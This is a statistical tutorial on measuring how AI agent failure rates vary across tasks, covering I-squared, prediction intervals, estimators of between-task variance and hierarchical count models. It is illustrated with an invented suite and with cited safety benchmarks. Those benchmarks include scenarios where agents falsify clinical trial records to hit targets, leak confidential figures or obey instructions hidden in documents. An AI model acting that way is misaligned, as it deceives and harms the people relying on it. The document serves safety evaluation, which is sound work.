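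I-squared is the share of the observed variation between studies or tasks that comes from real differences rather than sampling error, although people often read a number like 85% as the amount of variation. *An absolute measure of heterogeneity for lnOR in meta-analysis* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) explains that I-squared approaches 100% as studies get larger, even if the real differences between them stay the same, because larger studies have less sampling error. Extra runs per task have the same effect in an evaluation. The table shows how I-squared would change in the invented example if evaluators changed only the number of runs.

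| Runs per task | Within-task part | I-squared | Standard deviation of true rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0528 | 53% | 25 points |
| 10 | 0.0106 | 85% | 25 points |
| 50 | 0.0021 | 97% | 25 points |
| 100 | 0.0011 | 98% | 25 points |

An evaluator who compared the first and last rows by I-squared would wrongly think the tasks had become much more varied. With a hundred runs per task, I-squared can reach 90% even when the tasks' true failure rates differ by only a few points.

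Yang and colleagues propose replacing I² with τ² / (τ² + 3.29), where 3.29 is the variance of the standard logistic distribution. This measure doesn't depend on the size of the studies. They derived it for comparisons between two treatments, so applying it to a single agent's failure rates would need a separate argument. It is also a share of variance on the log-odds scale, so it isn't comparable with the intraclass correlation of 0.38 calculated from the rates. For an agent evaluation, it is simplest to report either the standard deviation of the true rates or τ, and to state which.

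### Measured spread in safety tests

Few published safety tests of agents report how much one agent's failure rate varies between tasks. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* presents ODCV-Bench, which tests agents under pressure to hit a target and is a good source of failure rates by task. Each of its 40 scenarios gives an agent a job to do in a simulated computer system with files and scripts. In one, the agent needs to recruit at least 50 patients for a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 patients on file are eligible. The other 25 have a laboratory value just above the limit. The agent can report the shortfall or change the records.

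Every scenario has two versions, one that orders the agent to reach the target and one that only makes reaching it attractive. Twelve models each ran once on each version, and a panel of four models graded the severity of any misconduct from 0 to 5. A median grade of 3 or more counted as a violation. Pooled over models and versions, the violation rate ranged from 0% in four scenarios to 83% in two, with a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points across the 40 scenarios.

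Similar tasks can have very different failure rates. In two of the scenarios, the agent checks whether experimental data meet a statistical threshold and then writes a report. Violations occurred in 67% of runs when the report was for a journal submission and in 4.5% when it was for renewing a research grant.

These scenario rates don't give the spread for any one agent, because they average over 12 models. A pooled rate of 50% could mean that every model fails half the time, or that half of the models always fail and the others never do. On average, a single agent's failure rate varies between scenarios at least as much as the pooled rate does, and it may vary much more. The models also differ a great deal. Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in 80 runs, while Grok 4.20 had them in 63% of its runs.

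Comparing the two versions of each scenario gives a rough estimate of how much a single agent's failure rate differs between scenarios. Qwen3.6-Max-Preview committed violations in 23 of its 80 runs. If the scenario made no difference, its two runs would have differed in outcome in about 16 of the 40 scenarios. They differed in only 3, which implies an intraclass correlation of about 0.8. For Llama 4 Maverick, outcomes differed in 8 of the 36 scenarios with two valid runs, compared with about 10 expected by chance, which implies a correlation of only about 0.2. The paired runs aren't true repeats, because the instructions changed between them and the researchers had set the models to produce as little random variation as possible. The correlations therefore measure how consistent a scenario's outcome is when the wording changes.

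Li and colleagues ran each of their benchmark's 24 safety tasks five times. The benchmark gives agents simulated email, chat, calendar and document services, and in the safety tasks the agent could, for example, leak confidential figures or obey instructions hidden in a document. Three of the models, run on the same scaffold with the same added instructions, each took an unsafe action in 23% of runs. The naive interval is about 15% to 31% for all three. The cluster bootstrap intervals are wider and differ between the models. Dividing the squared width of each by the squared width of the naive interval gives a rough design effect, and from that an intraclass correlation.

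| Model | Unsafe runs | Cluster bootstrap interval | Approximate design effect | Implied intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 23% | 11% to 35% | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| GLM-5 | 23% | 10% to 38% | 3.5 | 0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23% | 8% to 40% | 4.5 | 0.9 |

The last two columns are approximate because the published intervals are rounded to whole percentages. Still, the three models appear to have the same average but quite different distributions of failures across tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 was close to the lumpy case, unsafe nearly every time on some tasks and hardly ever on the rest, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's failures were spread over more tasks.

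Some of this spread comes from the number of services a task involves. Across all the models and scaffolds, agents took unsafe actions about 10 percentage points more often on safety tasks that involved several services than on those that involved one. Adjusting for a feature like this leaves less variance between tasks, so the remaining variance depends partly on how much evaluators know about the tasks in advance.

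### Measured spread in task success

More is known about how much an agent's rate of *completing* tasks varies. A failure here is a wrong answer or an unfinished job, and safety failures may not follow the same pattern.

Mustahsan and colleagues measured the intraclass correlation of correct answers on two sets of questions, mostly with 64 runs per question. They used all 165 questions in the GAIA validation set, which require reasoning and tools and come in three levels of difficulty. They also drew 50 questions at random from FRAMES, which tests whether a model can find and combine facts from several documents.

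| Questions | GPT-4o with search | GPT-5 with search |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA, level 1 (easiest) | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| GAIA, level 2 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| GAIA, level 3 (hardest) | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| FRAMES | 0.74 | 0.50 |

The newer model had the higher correlation on GAIA but the lower one on FRAMES. The correlation therefore depends on both the agent and the tasks, so an evaluator can't assume that a value reported for a benchmark holds for a new model.

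The researchers interpret a correlation of 0.75 or more between runs on the same question as good reliability, because the agent then behaves consistently. But a high correlation also makes the result on a new task harder to predict, because repeated runs on one question add little information about other questions. With 64 runs per question and a correlation of 0.75, the design effect is about 48, so the 64 runs give about as much information about the average failure rate as 1.3 runs on different questions.

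Success rates can also vary widely between tasks despite a low correlation when the outcome is rare. GPT-4o answered only 6.6% of the level 3 questions correctly, and its correlation of 0.30 was the lowest in the study. But its true success rates still had a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points, twice its average success rate. Dangerous failures are often rare too, so a correlation of 0.30 in a safety test isn't good evidence that the tasks have similar failure rates.

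These estimates take the variance of the observed rates as the between-task variance, without subtracting the within-task part. This makes the correlation too high when there are few runs. In the level 3 results for GPT-4o, the estimate falls steadily from 0.43 with two runs per question to 0.30 with 64. The researchers describe this as the estimate converging, and recommend at least 32 runs for complex tasks. Most of the fall occurs because more runs reduce the effect of chance on the observed rates. With 64 runs the remaining error is tiny, so the published values are fine, but evaluators with five or ten runs should subtract the within-task part rather than add runs until it is negligible.

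Coding agents can be even closer to the lumpy case. Nguyen ran a small model, Gemma 4 E4B, eight times on each of 128 programming tasks. It typically solves about one in five of them. If it had a 20% chance of success on every task, it would fail all eight runs on about 21 tasks and pass all eight on none. Instead, it failed every run on 83 tasks, passed every run on 10, and had mixed results on the other 35. When Nguyen repeated the test on the same tasks, the overall success rate changed by just 1.2 percentage points, because the same tasks kept giving the same results.

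Even the task may be too small a unit of analysis here, because tasks from the same code repository tended to succeed or fail together. One modified agent's success rate across runs on the 128 tasks was 4.1 percentage points higher than the original agent's, a large gain compared with the run-to-run noise. But the gain did not meet the threshold fixed in advance for Nguyen's test, which treated each repository as a cluster (p = 0.04, against a required 0.025).

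Li and colleagues compared success and safety for the same agent, which is rare. In a pilot, they ran Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 30 times on each of 40 tasks, some of them safety tasks. They then split each task's runs into two halves and checked how closely the rates in the two halves matched. Converting this measure of repeatability into an intraclass correlation gives about 0.59 for completing ordinary tasks and 0.36 for unsafe actions on safety tasks. So for this agent, success depended more on the task than unsafe behaviour did. With ten runs per task, an evaluator who applied the success correlation to the safety results would use a design effect of 6.3, when the correct figure is about 4.2. The same correlation would be too low for Claude Opus 4.6, whose unsafe actions had an implied correlation of about 0.9.

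## Computing a prediction interval for a new task

In the invented data set, the failure rates of the 12 tasks differ far more than chance would explain. To predict the failure rate on a thirteenth task, an evaluator has to combine the spread between tasks with the uncertainty about the center of that spread. Meta-analysts do this with a formula that Higgins and colleagues proposed in 2009 for predicting a treatment's effect in a new trial.

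### Deriving the formula

The formula treats each task's failure rate, expressed as log-odds, as a draw from a bell curve with an unknown centre and a standard deviation of tau. The suite provides an estimate of the centre, with a standard error (SE). If the evaluator knew tau exactly, the derivation would take three steps:

1. The new task's log-odds differ from the true centre by a random amount with variance tau².
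2. The estimated centre differs from the true centre by a random amount with variance SE².
3. The new task played no part in the estimate, so the two amounts are independent and their variances add up. The new task's log-odds therefore differ from the *estimated* centre by an amount with variance tau² + SE².

A 95% range would then be the estimated centre plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of that sum. But analysts have to estimate tau, usually from few studies, so Higgins and colleagues replaced 1.96 with a larger multiplier from the t distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom, where k is the number of studies (here, tasks):

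prediction interval = centre ± t(k − 2) × √(tau² + SE²)

The tau² term accounts for real differences between tasks, SE² accounts for uncertainty about the centre, and the t multiplier roughly accounts for uncertainty about tau. Testing more tasks shrinks SE² towards zero and the multiplier towards 1.96. It doesn't shrink the true tau², which is a property of the tasks themselves. It only makes the estimate of tau² more accurate, and that estimate may well rise.

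The result is a range for the new task's long-run failure rate. The share of failures in the task's first ten runs could easily fall outside that range by chance. If the new task comes from an untested family, k is the number of families, and each family contributes one result.

### The interval for the invented data

As before, we add half a failure and half a non-failure to every task's counts. The sampling variance of a task's log-odds is then approximately 1/(failures + 0.5) + 1/(non-failures + 0.5).

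| Failures in 10 runs | Number of tasks | Log-odds | Sampling variance | Weight of each task in the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | −3.04 | 2.10 | 5% |
| 1 | 3 | −1.85 | 0.77 | 9% |
| 2 | 2 | −1.22 | 0.52 | 11% |
| 3 | 1 | −0.76 | 0.42 | 11% |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.36 | 12% |
| 9 | 1 | 1.85 | 0.77 | 9% |

The DerSimonian-Laird method estimates tau² from Q, the measure of total spread also used to compute I-squared. Here Q is 24.3, and it would average about 11 if the tasks had identical rates. The method divides the excess of 13.3 by a scaling factor, Σw − (Σw²)/(Σw), where w is each task's precision, or 1 divided by its sampling variance. The factor is 14.3 here, so tau² is 13.3/14.3 = 0.93 and tau is 0.96.

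The prediction interval is centred on a weighted average of the tasks' log-odds, with each task weighted by 1/(sampling variance + tau²). This average is −1.29, and its standard error is 1 divided by the square root of the total weight, or 0.39.

With 12 tasks there are 10 degrees of freedom and the multiplier is 2.228. The square root of 0.93 + 0.15 is 1.04, so the prediction interval extends 2.31 on either side of −1.29, from −3.60 to 1.03. As failure rates, this is about 3% to 74%. The usual 95% confidence interval for the centre, −1.29 ± 1.96 × 0.39, converts to 11% to 37%.

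For a firm that wants to automate its refunds, the prediction interval shows that this suite provides very little information about how often the agent would fail at that task. The same t distribution gives about a 12% chance that a new task's failure rate is above 50%. The firm would learn far more by running the agent on the refund task itself than by refining the calculation.

The next table shows how the two intervals would change with a larger suite if the estimates of the centre and tau stayed the same.

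| Suite | Confidence interval for the centre | Prediction interval for a new task |
|---|---|---|
| 12 tasks, 10 runs each | 11% to 37% | 3% to 74% |
| 12 tasks, unlimited runs | 14% to 32% | 3% to 72% |
| 100 tasks, 10 runs each | 18% to 26% | 4% to 66% |
| Unlimited tasks | 22% exactly | 4% to 65% |

### The centre is not the average failure rate

Log-odds of −1.29 correspond to a failure rate of 22%, which is an estimate for the median task. The average failure rate is different because converting log-odds to rates stretches some parts of the scale more than others. For example, two tasks with failure rates of 5% and 50% have an average rate of 27.5%, but averaging their log-odds and converting back gives 19%. When most rates are low, a few high ones pull the average above the median. If the tasks' log-odds follow a bell curve with a centre of −1.29 and a tau of 0.96, the average failure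 rate is about 25%.

Neither figure matches the data very well. The agent failed 20% of all runs, and it failed the middle tasks only once in ten runs. The fitted values are higher partly because the added halves turn a rate of 0% into 4.5%, and partly because the four tasks without failures get only a fifth of the weight. An evaluator who needs the average failure rate should calculate it from the task rates and not report 22% or the interval around it.

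The added halves probably make tau too small as well. Matching the standard deviation of 25 percentage points from the direct subtraction requires a tau of roughly 2, which would give a prediction interval from well under 1% to around 90%. Adding a quarter instead of a half makes little difference, giving an interval of 2% to 76%. A better solution is to fit a model directly to the failure counts.

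### Disputed choices in the formula

The choice of k − 2 degrees of freedom has no rigorous derivation. Earlier researchers had suggested k − 1, k − 2 or k − 4 for the average effect, and Higgins and colleagues chose k − 2 as a "compromise" that still works with three studies. *When should meta-analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* (Jackson and White, 2018) calls the step ad hoc. In a 2021 mailing-list reply, *Predictive interval in MA with less than 10 studies*, Viechtbauer, who wrote the metafor software package, describes it as a heuristic to account for estimating both the centre and tau. Using k − 2 doesn't protect against rates that don't follow a bell curve. By default, metafor uses the normal multiplier of 1.96 instead.

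The choice of multiplier makes little difference for the invented data. The upper end of the interval is 74% with k − 2 degrees of freedom, 73% with k − 1, and 68% with the normal multiplier. The choice matters much more with three tasks, because the multiplier is 12.7 with k − 2 and 4.3 with k − 1.

Analysts also disagree about how to estimate tau. DerSimonian-Laird chooses the tau at which the expected spread equals the observed spread, which doesn't require a bell curve. The main alternative, restricted maximum likelihood (REML), assumes a bell curve and finds the tau that makes the data most probable, allowing for the centre having been estimated from the same data. Jackson and White note that REML is the better choice if the bell curve is right, and that simulations have found it fairly robust if it isn't. A third method, Paule-Mandel, adjusts tau until the recalculated Q equals k −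 1.

| Estimator | tau² for the invented data | Prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| DerSimonian-Laird | 0.93 | 3% to 74% |
| REML | 1.01 | 2% to 75% |
| Paule-Mandel | 1.09 | 2% to 77% |

The estimators don't always agree this closely. Nagashima, Noma and Furukawa (2018), in *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis*, analysed a made-up set of ten trials of a blood pressure drug, for which DerSimonian-Laird gives a tau² of 0.023 and REML gives 0.070. The standard interval, based on the DerSimonian-Laird estimate, was 0.85 units long, while a variant that uses the REML estimate and a different standard error was 1.32 units long. When the estimates differ this much, there are probably too few tasks to determine tau, whichever estimator you use.

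### How often the intervals contain the new value

Statisticians test these intervals by simulation. They choose a true centre and tau, generate a set of studies, calculate the interval, draw one more true effect, and check whether the interval contains it. Over many repetitions, a 95% interval should contain the new effect 95% of the time.

In *Random effects meta-analysis*, Partlett and Riley (2016) ran an early test with 10,000 repetitions for each combination of the number of studies and the size of the real differences between them. They used REML, and the results below are for studies of equal size. The rows give the ratio of tau² to the sampling variance of a typical study.

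| tau² relative to sampling variance | 3 studies | 5 studies | 7 studies | 10 studies | 100 studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.6% | 94.9% | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| 1 | 100% | 92.8% | 89.0% | 88.3% | 94.9% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 95.0% | 89.6% | 87.2% | 94.5% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 99.2% | 96.8% | 93.9% | 91.5% |

The formula works well when real differences are much larger than the sampling noise, and otherwise tends to give intervals that are too narrow. The near-perfect results for three studies come from the multiplier of 12.7, which makes the intervals so wide that they contain almost any value. Partlett and Riley also tried k − 3 degrees of freedom, which did not consistently help, and found similar results with DerSimonian-Laird.

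In the invented data, tau² is about 1.2 times the typical sampling variance, so the row for a ratio of 1 is closest. It suggests that, with 12 tasks, an interval labelled 95% would contain a new task's rate only about 88% of the time, even if the log-odds were exactly normally distributed. More runs per task would barely narrow the interval, but they can make its label more accurate, because reducing the sampling variance moves the suite towards the top row.

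Those simulations drew the study results from bell curves. One of Nagashima and colleagues' simulations was closer to failure counts, because each patient either had an event or didn't. It used groups of 20 to 200 patients, added 0.5 to the counts when one was zero, and ran 25,000 repetitions per setting. With 6 or more studies, the standard formula's interval again contained the new value too rarely when tau² was 0.1 or less, and close to 95% of the time when tau² was 0.6. The smallest groups were twice the size of a ten-run task, so these results may be too favourable for agent evaluations.

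### What "95%" refers to

An interval that passes such a test contains the new value 95% of the time *on average over repeated suites*. The interval from any particular suite might cover nearly all of the task population, or half of it.

Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026) measured how much coverage varies from one prediction interval to another in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*. They simulated 3,024 scenarios with 3 to 100 studies, usually with 5,000 repetitions each, and recorded what share of the true effects each interval covered. In one scenario with five studies and large differences between their true effects, a method's coverage averaged almost exactly 95%, but very few of its intervals had coverage close to that. About 60% of the intervals covered more than 99% of the true effects, and a small number that covered only 20% to 60%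 brought the average down.

With seven studies and an I-squared of 71%, mean coverage was about 94% for Nagashima and colleagues' method and roughly 80% to 90% for the others. Median coverage was 98% to 99% for that method and the versions of the standard formula that use a t multiplier. The typical interval was therefore too wide, but a minority were much too narrow, and an evaluator with a single suite can't tell which kind they have.

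Wide intervals from small suites are therefore weak evidence that an agent is erratic. Mátrai and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain a result from medicine. Among 479 meta-analyses with a statistically significant average effect, 72% had a prediction interval that included the value for no effect. Half of the meta-analyses in that collection had four studies or fewer, so wide intervals were to be expected.

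Researchers still disagree about how many studies a prediction interval needs. In the Cochrane Handbook for medical reviews, *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter by Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, describes prediction intervals as a useful way to show variation between studies, and the handbook encourages them when there are at least five studies. Partlett and Riley also consider five enough if the studies are of similar size and I-squared is above about 30%. Mátrai and colleagues advise against reporting an interval with fewer than 15 studies, or fewer than 30 if I-squared is below 50%. Much of this disagreement is about how the interval will be used. Intervals that are right on average may be good enough for a field that publishes hundreds of them, but a company deciding whether to deploy one agent has to rely on a single interval.

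The hypothetical suite is too small by the stricter standard. An evaluator could still report the prediction interval of 3% to 74%, preferably with the 12 individual results next to it and a statement that the interval's real coverage is uncertain.

A *tolerance interval* answers the company's question more directly. It covers at least a chosen share of the population, such as 90% of tasks, with a chosen level of confidence. It is usually wider than a prediction interval because it has to reach that coverage for most suites, not just on average across them. Mátrai and colleagues note that meta-analysts rarely use it.

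### Allowing for uncertainty about tau

Most of the undercoverage comes from treating the estimate of tau as exact, when 12 tasks give only a very rough estimate. The Q-profile method, a standard check, gives a confidence interval containing every value of tau² for which the recalculated Q would fall within the range expected by chance. For the invented data, the 95% interval for tau² is 0.09 to 5.1. The range for a new task would be 13% to 42% if tau² were known to be 0.09, and 0.2% to 96% if it were known to be 5.1. The standard formula uses a single value between these two and accounts for the uncertainty in tau² only through its slightly larger multiplier.

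Nagashima and colleagues replaced the single estimate with a whole distribution of plausible values, and Noma and Schwarzer (2026), in *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation*, developed the idea further. Both methods start by calculating, for each possible tau², how likely the studies would be to show more spread than they actually did. This probability is small when tau² is small and approaches 1 as tau² grows, so it can serve as a cumulative distribution for tau², which statisticians call a *confidence distribution*. Unlike a Bayesian analysis, it doesn't require a prior judgement about tau. In Noma and Schwarzer's version, the computer then repeats three steps thousands of times:

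1. Draw a value of tau² from the confidence distribution.
2. Recalculate the centre and its standard error for that tau², and draw a plausible centre.
3. Draw a new effect from a bell curve with that centre and that tau².

The prediction interval is the middle 95% of the new effects. Some draws have a large tau² and produce extreme effects, so the interval is usually wider than the standard one.

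In one set of simulations by Nagashima and colleagues, with 3 to 25 studies, intervals from the standard formula contained the new value about 90% of the time. Coverage for their own method stayed close to 95%, with a low of 93.6% when there were three studies and very small real differences between them. Noma and Schwarzer ran 5,000 repetitions per scenario, with 4 to 20 studies and values of tau² up to 0.20. Coverage for the standard methods was well below 95%, especially with five studies. The new method they tested generally matched or exceeded the coverage of Nagashima and colleagues' method, with slightly wider intervals, and its coverage sometimes exceeded 95% when the real differences were small.

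The choice of method can noticeably change the interval in a real analysis. Higgins and colleagues applied their formula to 14 studies of how well people with eating disorders switch between tasks, and obtained a prediction interval of −0.01 to 0.74 for the effect in a new study. On the same data, the method of Nagashima and colleagues gives −0.13 to 0.85. The Bayesian analysis by Higgins and colleagues allows for the uncertainty about tau in a different way but gives almost the same interval, −0.12 to 0.84.

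In a safety evaluation, an interval that is too narrow is usually the more serious mistake, because it can make an untested task look acceptable. Mátrai and colleagues recommend the method of Nagashima and colleagues in such cases, given enough studies. None of these methods solves the problem of small counts, because they all treat each study's sampling variance as known. Noma and Schwarzer warn that this is less accurate for rare events and small studies. Both conditions apply to a task with no failures in ten runs, and its variance of 2.10 comes almost entirely from the half failure the evaluator added.

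### When the estimate of tau is zero

Suppose the 24 failures in the invented data had been spread more evenly over the 12 tasks, as 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4. The counts would then vary no more than expected by chance, so DerSimonian-Laird would set tau to zero. The formula would lose its largest term, and the prediction interval (18% to 36%) would be almost identical to the confidence interval for the centre (18% to 35%).

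The Q-profile confidence interval for tau² would extend to 1.07, above the 0.93 estimated from the original invented data, so an evaluator could not safely conclude that every new task will have a failure rate near 26%.

The estimate of tau is often zero when real differences are small. In a scenario with 30 studies and an I-squared of 33%, Mátrai and colleagues found that this produced a cluster of intervals that covered only about 40% of the true effects. Another published method shrinks the observed results until their spread matches the estimate of tau, then uses the outer percentiles as the interval. When the estimate is zero, this method returns a single number instead of an interval.

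A confidence distribution helps because it still gives some weight to larger values of tau. Noma and Schwarzer analysed six trials of blood-thinning drugs for preventing strokes, for which the estimated tau was zero. The standard formula predicted that the odds of a stroke with the drug in a new trial would be 0.24 to 0.59 times the odds without it. Their method gave a range of 0.20 to 0.77. Both ranges predict a benefit, but the second allows for a much smaller one.

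### Unequal numbers of runs

Some tasks may have more usable runs than others, for instance because runs on long tasks hit a step limit. Partlett and Riley simulated meta-analyses in which one study was ten times the size of the rest. When tau² equaled the sampling variance of the smaller studies, the standard interval contained the new value only 87% to 88% of the time with 5 to 10 studies. With a mixture of large and small studies, the interval contained the new value too rarely with five studies (about 90% of the time) and too often with a hundred (99%).

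Adjusted formulas can give even worse intervals. Partlett and Riley compared blood pressure in the treatment and control groups *before* treatment, using seven trials of 172 to 6,991 patients each. Most methods gave a prediction interval of about −0.9 to 1.0 for the difference in a new trial. One method, which estimates its own degrees of freedom, gave an interval of −41 to 41.

Planning the same number of runs for every task is sensible, but the tasks can still differ in precision on the log-odds scale, because precision also depends on the failure rate. In the invented data, every task has ten runs, yet the sampling variance is nearly six times as large for a task with no failures as for one with five. If chance turns one failure into none, the task's log-odds and weight both fall. Jackson and White describe this link between results and weights as a possible source of bias in the average,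 and it is worst for small studies with yes-or-no outcomes.

### Failure rates near zero and near one

The formula also assumes that log-odds are normally distributed across the task population. The confidence interval for the centre depends less on this assumption, because averages of many tasks tend towards a normal distribution. The prediction interval depends directly on the distribution's shape, because a new task is a single draw from it. Jackson and White expect prediction intervals to be more sensitive to this assumption than any other result of a meta-analysis, and point out that nobody can test it for a study that hasn't happened yet.

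The prediction interval can be badly wrong for the lumpy agent, which always fails one task in ten and never fails the rest. Suppose a suite has 20 tasks with ten runs each, and the agent fails every run on two tasks and none on the other 18. After adding the halves, the formula gives an interval of about 0.6% to 55%, which contains no task's true failure rate. The error at the lower end is harmless, but the upper end implies that the agent will probably fail a new task at most about half the time, even though it fails one task in ten on every run. With 100 runs per task, the upper end would still be only 89%.

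Part of the problem is the shape of the distribution. Another part is the correction. With ten runs, adding the halves keeps every task's estimated failure rate between 4.5% and 95.5%, which hides the extreme rates that make this agent dangerous.

When Mátrai and colleagues repeated their simulations with skewed distributions and with one that had two peaks, average coverage hardly changed. This result may not carry over to agent failures, because they simulated differences in a continuous measurement, such as a depression score, rather than small counts. Their two-peaked distribution was also a mix of two bell curves, which is much less extreme than a population of tasks that an agent either always or never fails. Real agents can be close to that extreme, as the small coding model that Nguyen tested was.

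Higgins and colleagues mention that Chebyshev's inequality can give an interval without assuming a bell curve. At least 95% of any distribution lies within 4.47 standard deviations of its mean. For the invented data, this would give a range of 0.4% to 95%, even if the estimated centre and tau were exactly right. Higgins and colleagues call such intervals impractically wide. Evaluators who sample tasks at random can get more useful distribution-free bounds from the task results.

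Analysts can also replace the bell curve with a distribution that has heavier tails or two peaks. When Higgins and colleagues used a heavier-tailed distribution for the eating-disorder studies, the Bayesian interval widened only slightly, from [−0.12, 0.84] to [−0.16, 0.89]. A distribution with two peaks would fit the lumpy agent better, but it has more quantities to estimate. In the invented suite, analysts would have to estimate the upper peak's location, width and share of the population from a single task with nine failures.

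## Fitting a hierarchical model to failure counts

The prediction interval of 3% to 74% for the invented data depends on adding half a failure and half a non-failure to every task's counts. A *hierarchical model* avoids this adjustment by working with the failure counts themselves. In this model, each task has its own failure rate, drawn from a common distribution. The evaluator finds distributions that make the observed counts reasonably probable, then draws from them to predict a new task's failure rate.

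### What goes wrong when a task has no failures

Adding a half is a convention, and an evaluator could add any other small number. The choice matters a lot for a task with no failures in ten runs.

| Amount added to failures and to non-failures | Estimated failure rate | Sampling variance of the log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5% | 2.1 |
| 0.1 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 100 |

Adding 0.5 to a count of zero failures gives too high a rate for a task that may never fail. Adding 0.01 gives a more plausible rate, but makes the sampling variance so large that the task has almost no weight.

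*Arcsine-based transformations for meta-analysis of proportions* (Lin and Xu, 2020) recommends fitting a model to the counts instead, which also avoids the bias that arises when a study's weight is linked to its result. *Persistent left ventricular systolic dysfunction at ≥6 months after SARS-CoV-2–associated MIS-C*, a review of lasting heart problems after an inflammatory illness linked to COVID-19, fitted such a model because seven of its ten patient groups had no cases. It used corrections of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01 only to check how much the answer depended on them.

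### Binomial counts with normal log-odds

One common model keeps the bell curve from the prediction-interval formula but applies it to the true failure rates, which nobody observes directly:

failures on task i ~ Binomial(runs on task i, pᵢ)

log-odds of pᵢ = μ + τzᵢ, where zᵢ ~ Normal(0, 1)

Here μ is the centre of the bell curve and τ is the between-task standard deviation. The first line describes the random variation between runs of one task, and the second describes the differences between tasks. For any choice of μ and τ, a computer can calculate the probability of, say, two failures in ten runs by averaging the binomial probability over all the failure rates the bell curve allows. Multiplying these probabilities across the 12 tasks gives the probability of the whole data set. A task with no failures needs no correction, because zero is an ordinary binomial outcome.

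Under the count model, the invented counts are most probable when μ is −2.05 and τ is about 1.8, which puts the median task's failure rate at 11%. The analysis with the added halves gave a μ of −1.29 and a τ of 0.96, which put the median task's failure rate at 22% and nearly halved the spread.

### The beta-binomial model

The second model describes the failure rates themselves with a beta distribution, which only takes values between 0 and 1:

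failures on task i ~ Binomial(runs on task i, pᵢ)

pᵢ ~ Beta(α, β)

The density of the beta distribution at a failure rate p is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1−p)^(β−1). If α is below 1, many tasks have failure rates close to zero. If β is also below 1, many others have rates close to one, as happens when an agent always fails some tasks and never fails others.

Evaluators can fit this model with a calculator, by choosing α and β to match the average failure rate and the between-task variance. The mean of a beta distribution, m, is α/(α + β), and its variance is m(1 − m)/(α + β + 1). The invented data have a mean of 0.20 and a between-task variance of 0.0604, so:

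α + β = 0.16/0.0604 − 1 = 1.65

α = 0.20 × 1.65 = 0.33

β = 0.80 × 1.65 = 1.32

The fitted distribution describes the agent's failure rate on a new task. Its mean is 20%, but its median is about 9%. On about 14% of new tasks, the agent would fail more than half the time, and the 95th percentile of the failure rate is about 75%. The next table compares these figures with those from the count model with normal log-odds and from the corrected analysis.

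| | Log-odds with added halves | Binomial with normal log-odds | Beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Median task | 22% | 11% | 9% |
| 95th percentile of tasks | 57% | 70% | 75% |
| Tasks that fail more than half the time | 9% | 12% | 14% |
| Tasks that fail less than 1% of the time | under 0.1% | 8% | 25% |
| Expected number of tasks, out of 12, with no failures in ten runs | 2.0 | 4.4 | 5.5 |

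The bottom row is a simple check of fit. The invented suite had four tasks with no failures, which is close to what both count models predict and twice what the corrected analysis implies. The count models give similar estimates for the risky tasks but different estimates of how many tasks are almost perfectly safe, because ten runs can't distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 2%.

None of these figures account for the uncertainty in the fitted α and β, which is large with only 12 tasks. Without the task that the agent failed nine times, α would be about 1.0 and β about 6.4, and the estimated share of tasks that the agent fails more than half the time would drop from 14% to about 1%.

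### Predicting a new task with a Bayesian fit

A Bayesian analysis carries this uncertainty through to the prediction. It starts from *prior* distributions, which express what the evaluator considers plausible before seeing the counts, and combines them with the data to get a *posterior* distribution. For the model with normal log-odds, the steps are:

1. Choose a prior for μ, the centre of the log-odds.
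2. Choose a prior for τ, which can't be negative. A common choice is a half-normal distribution, the right half of a bell curve centred on zero.
3. Use sampling software to draw several thousand pairs of μ and τ from the posterior. Pairs that explain the counts well come up more often.
4. For each pair, draw the log-odds of one new task from a bell curve with that centre and that standard deviation, and convert them to a failure rate.
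5. Sort the new failure rates. The middle 95% form the prediction interval, and the share above 50% is the chance that a new task fails more than half the time.

Evaluators can easily leave out the fourth step because the software automatically reports an interval for μ. That interval covers only the centre of the population, so it has the same limitation as a confidence interval. To predict the *number of failures* in the new task's first ten runs, the evaluator also has to draw a binomial count from each simulated rate.

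The UK AI Security Institute has released software for fitting such models, which Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues describe in *HiBayES* (2025). They run four sampling chains and check that the chains agree before using the results. Their usual prior for the overall centre is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the log-odds scale, which puts 95% of its weight on rates between 12% and 88%. This prior is a poor choice for safety failures, though it may suit accuracy on a benchmark. A median failure rate of 1% would be 4.6 standard deviations from the prior's centre, and a small suite might not contain enough data to outweigh the prior.

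### How much the prior on tau matters

With 12 tasks, the prior on τ has a large effect on the prediction. The table shows approximate results for the invented data under four half-normal priors on τ, each with a flat prior on μ. A half-normal prior with scale 1 gives τ a 95% chance of being below about 2, and this bound is proportional to the scale.

| Scale of the half-normal prior | Posterior median of τ | 95% interval for a new task | Chance that a new task fails more than half the time |
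|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 13% to 30% | almost zero |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 1% to 67% | 7% |
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.3% to 82% | 12% |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.1% to 91% | 15% |

The prior with scale 0.1 practically rules out large differences between tasks, so the upper end of the interval is only 30%, even though the agent failed nine times out of ten on one of the 12 tasks. Luettgau and colleagues use this scale for differences between subject areas such as coding and reasoning, and a scale of 0.5 for differences between agent tasks. The 0.1 scale hardly affects their estimates for the areas they tested, because each has over a thousand answers, but it would probably make a prediction for an untested area much too confident.

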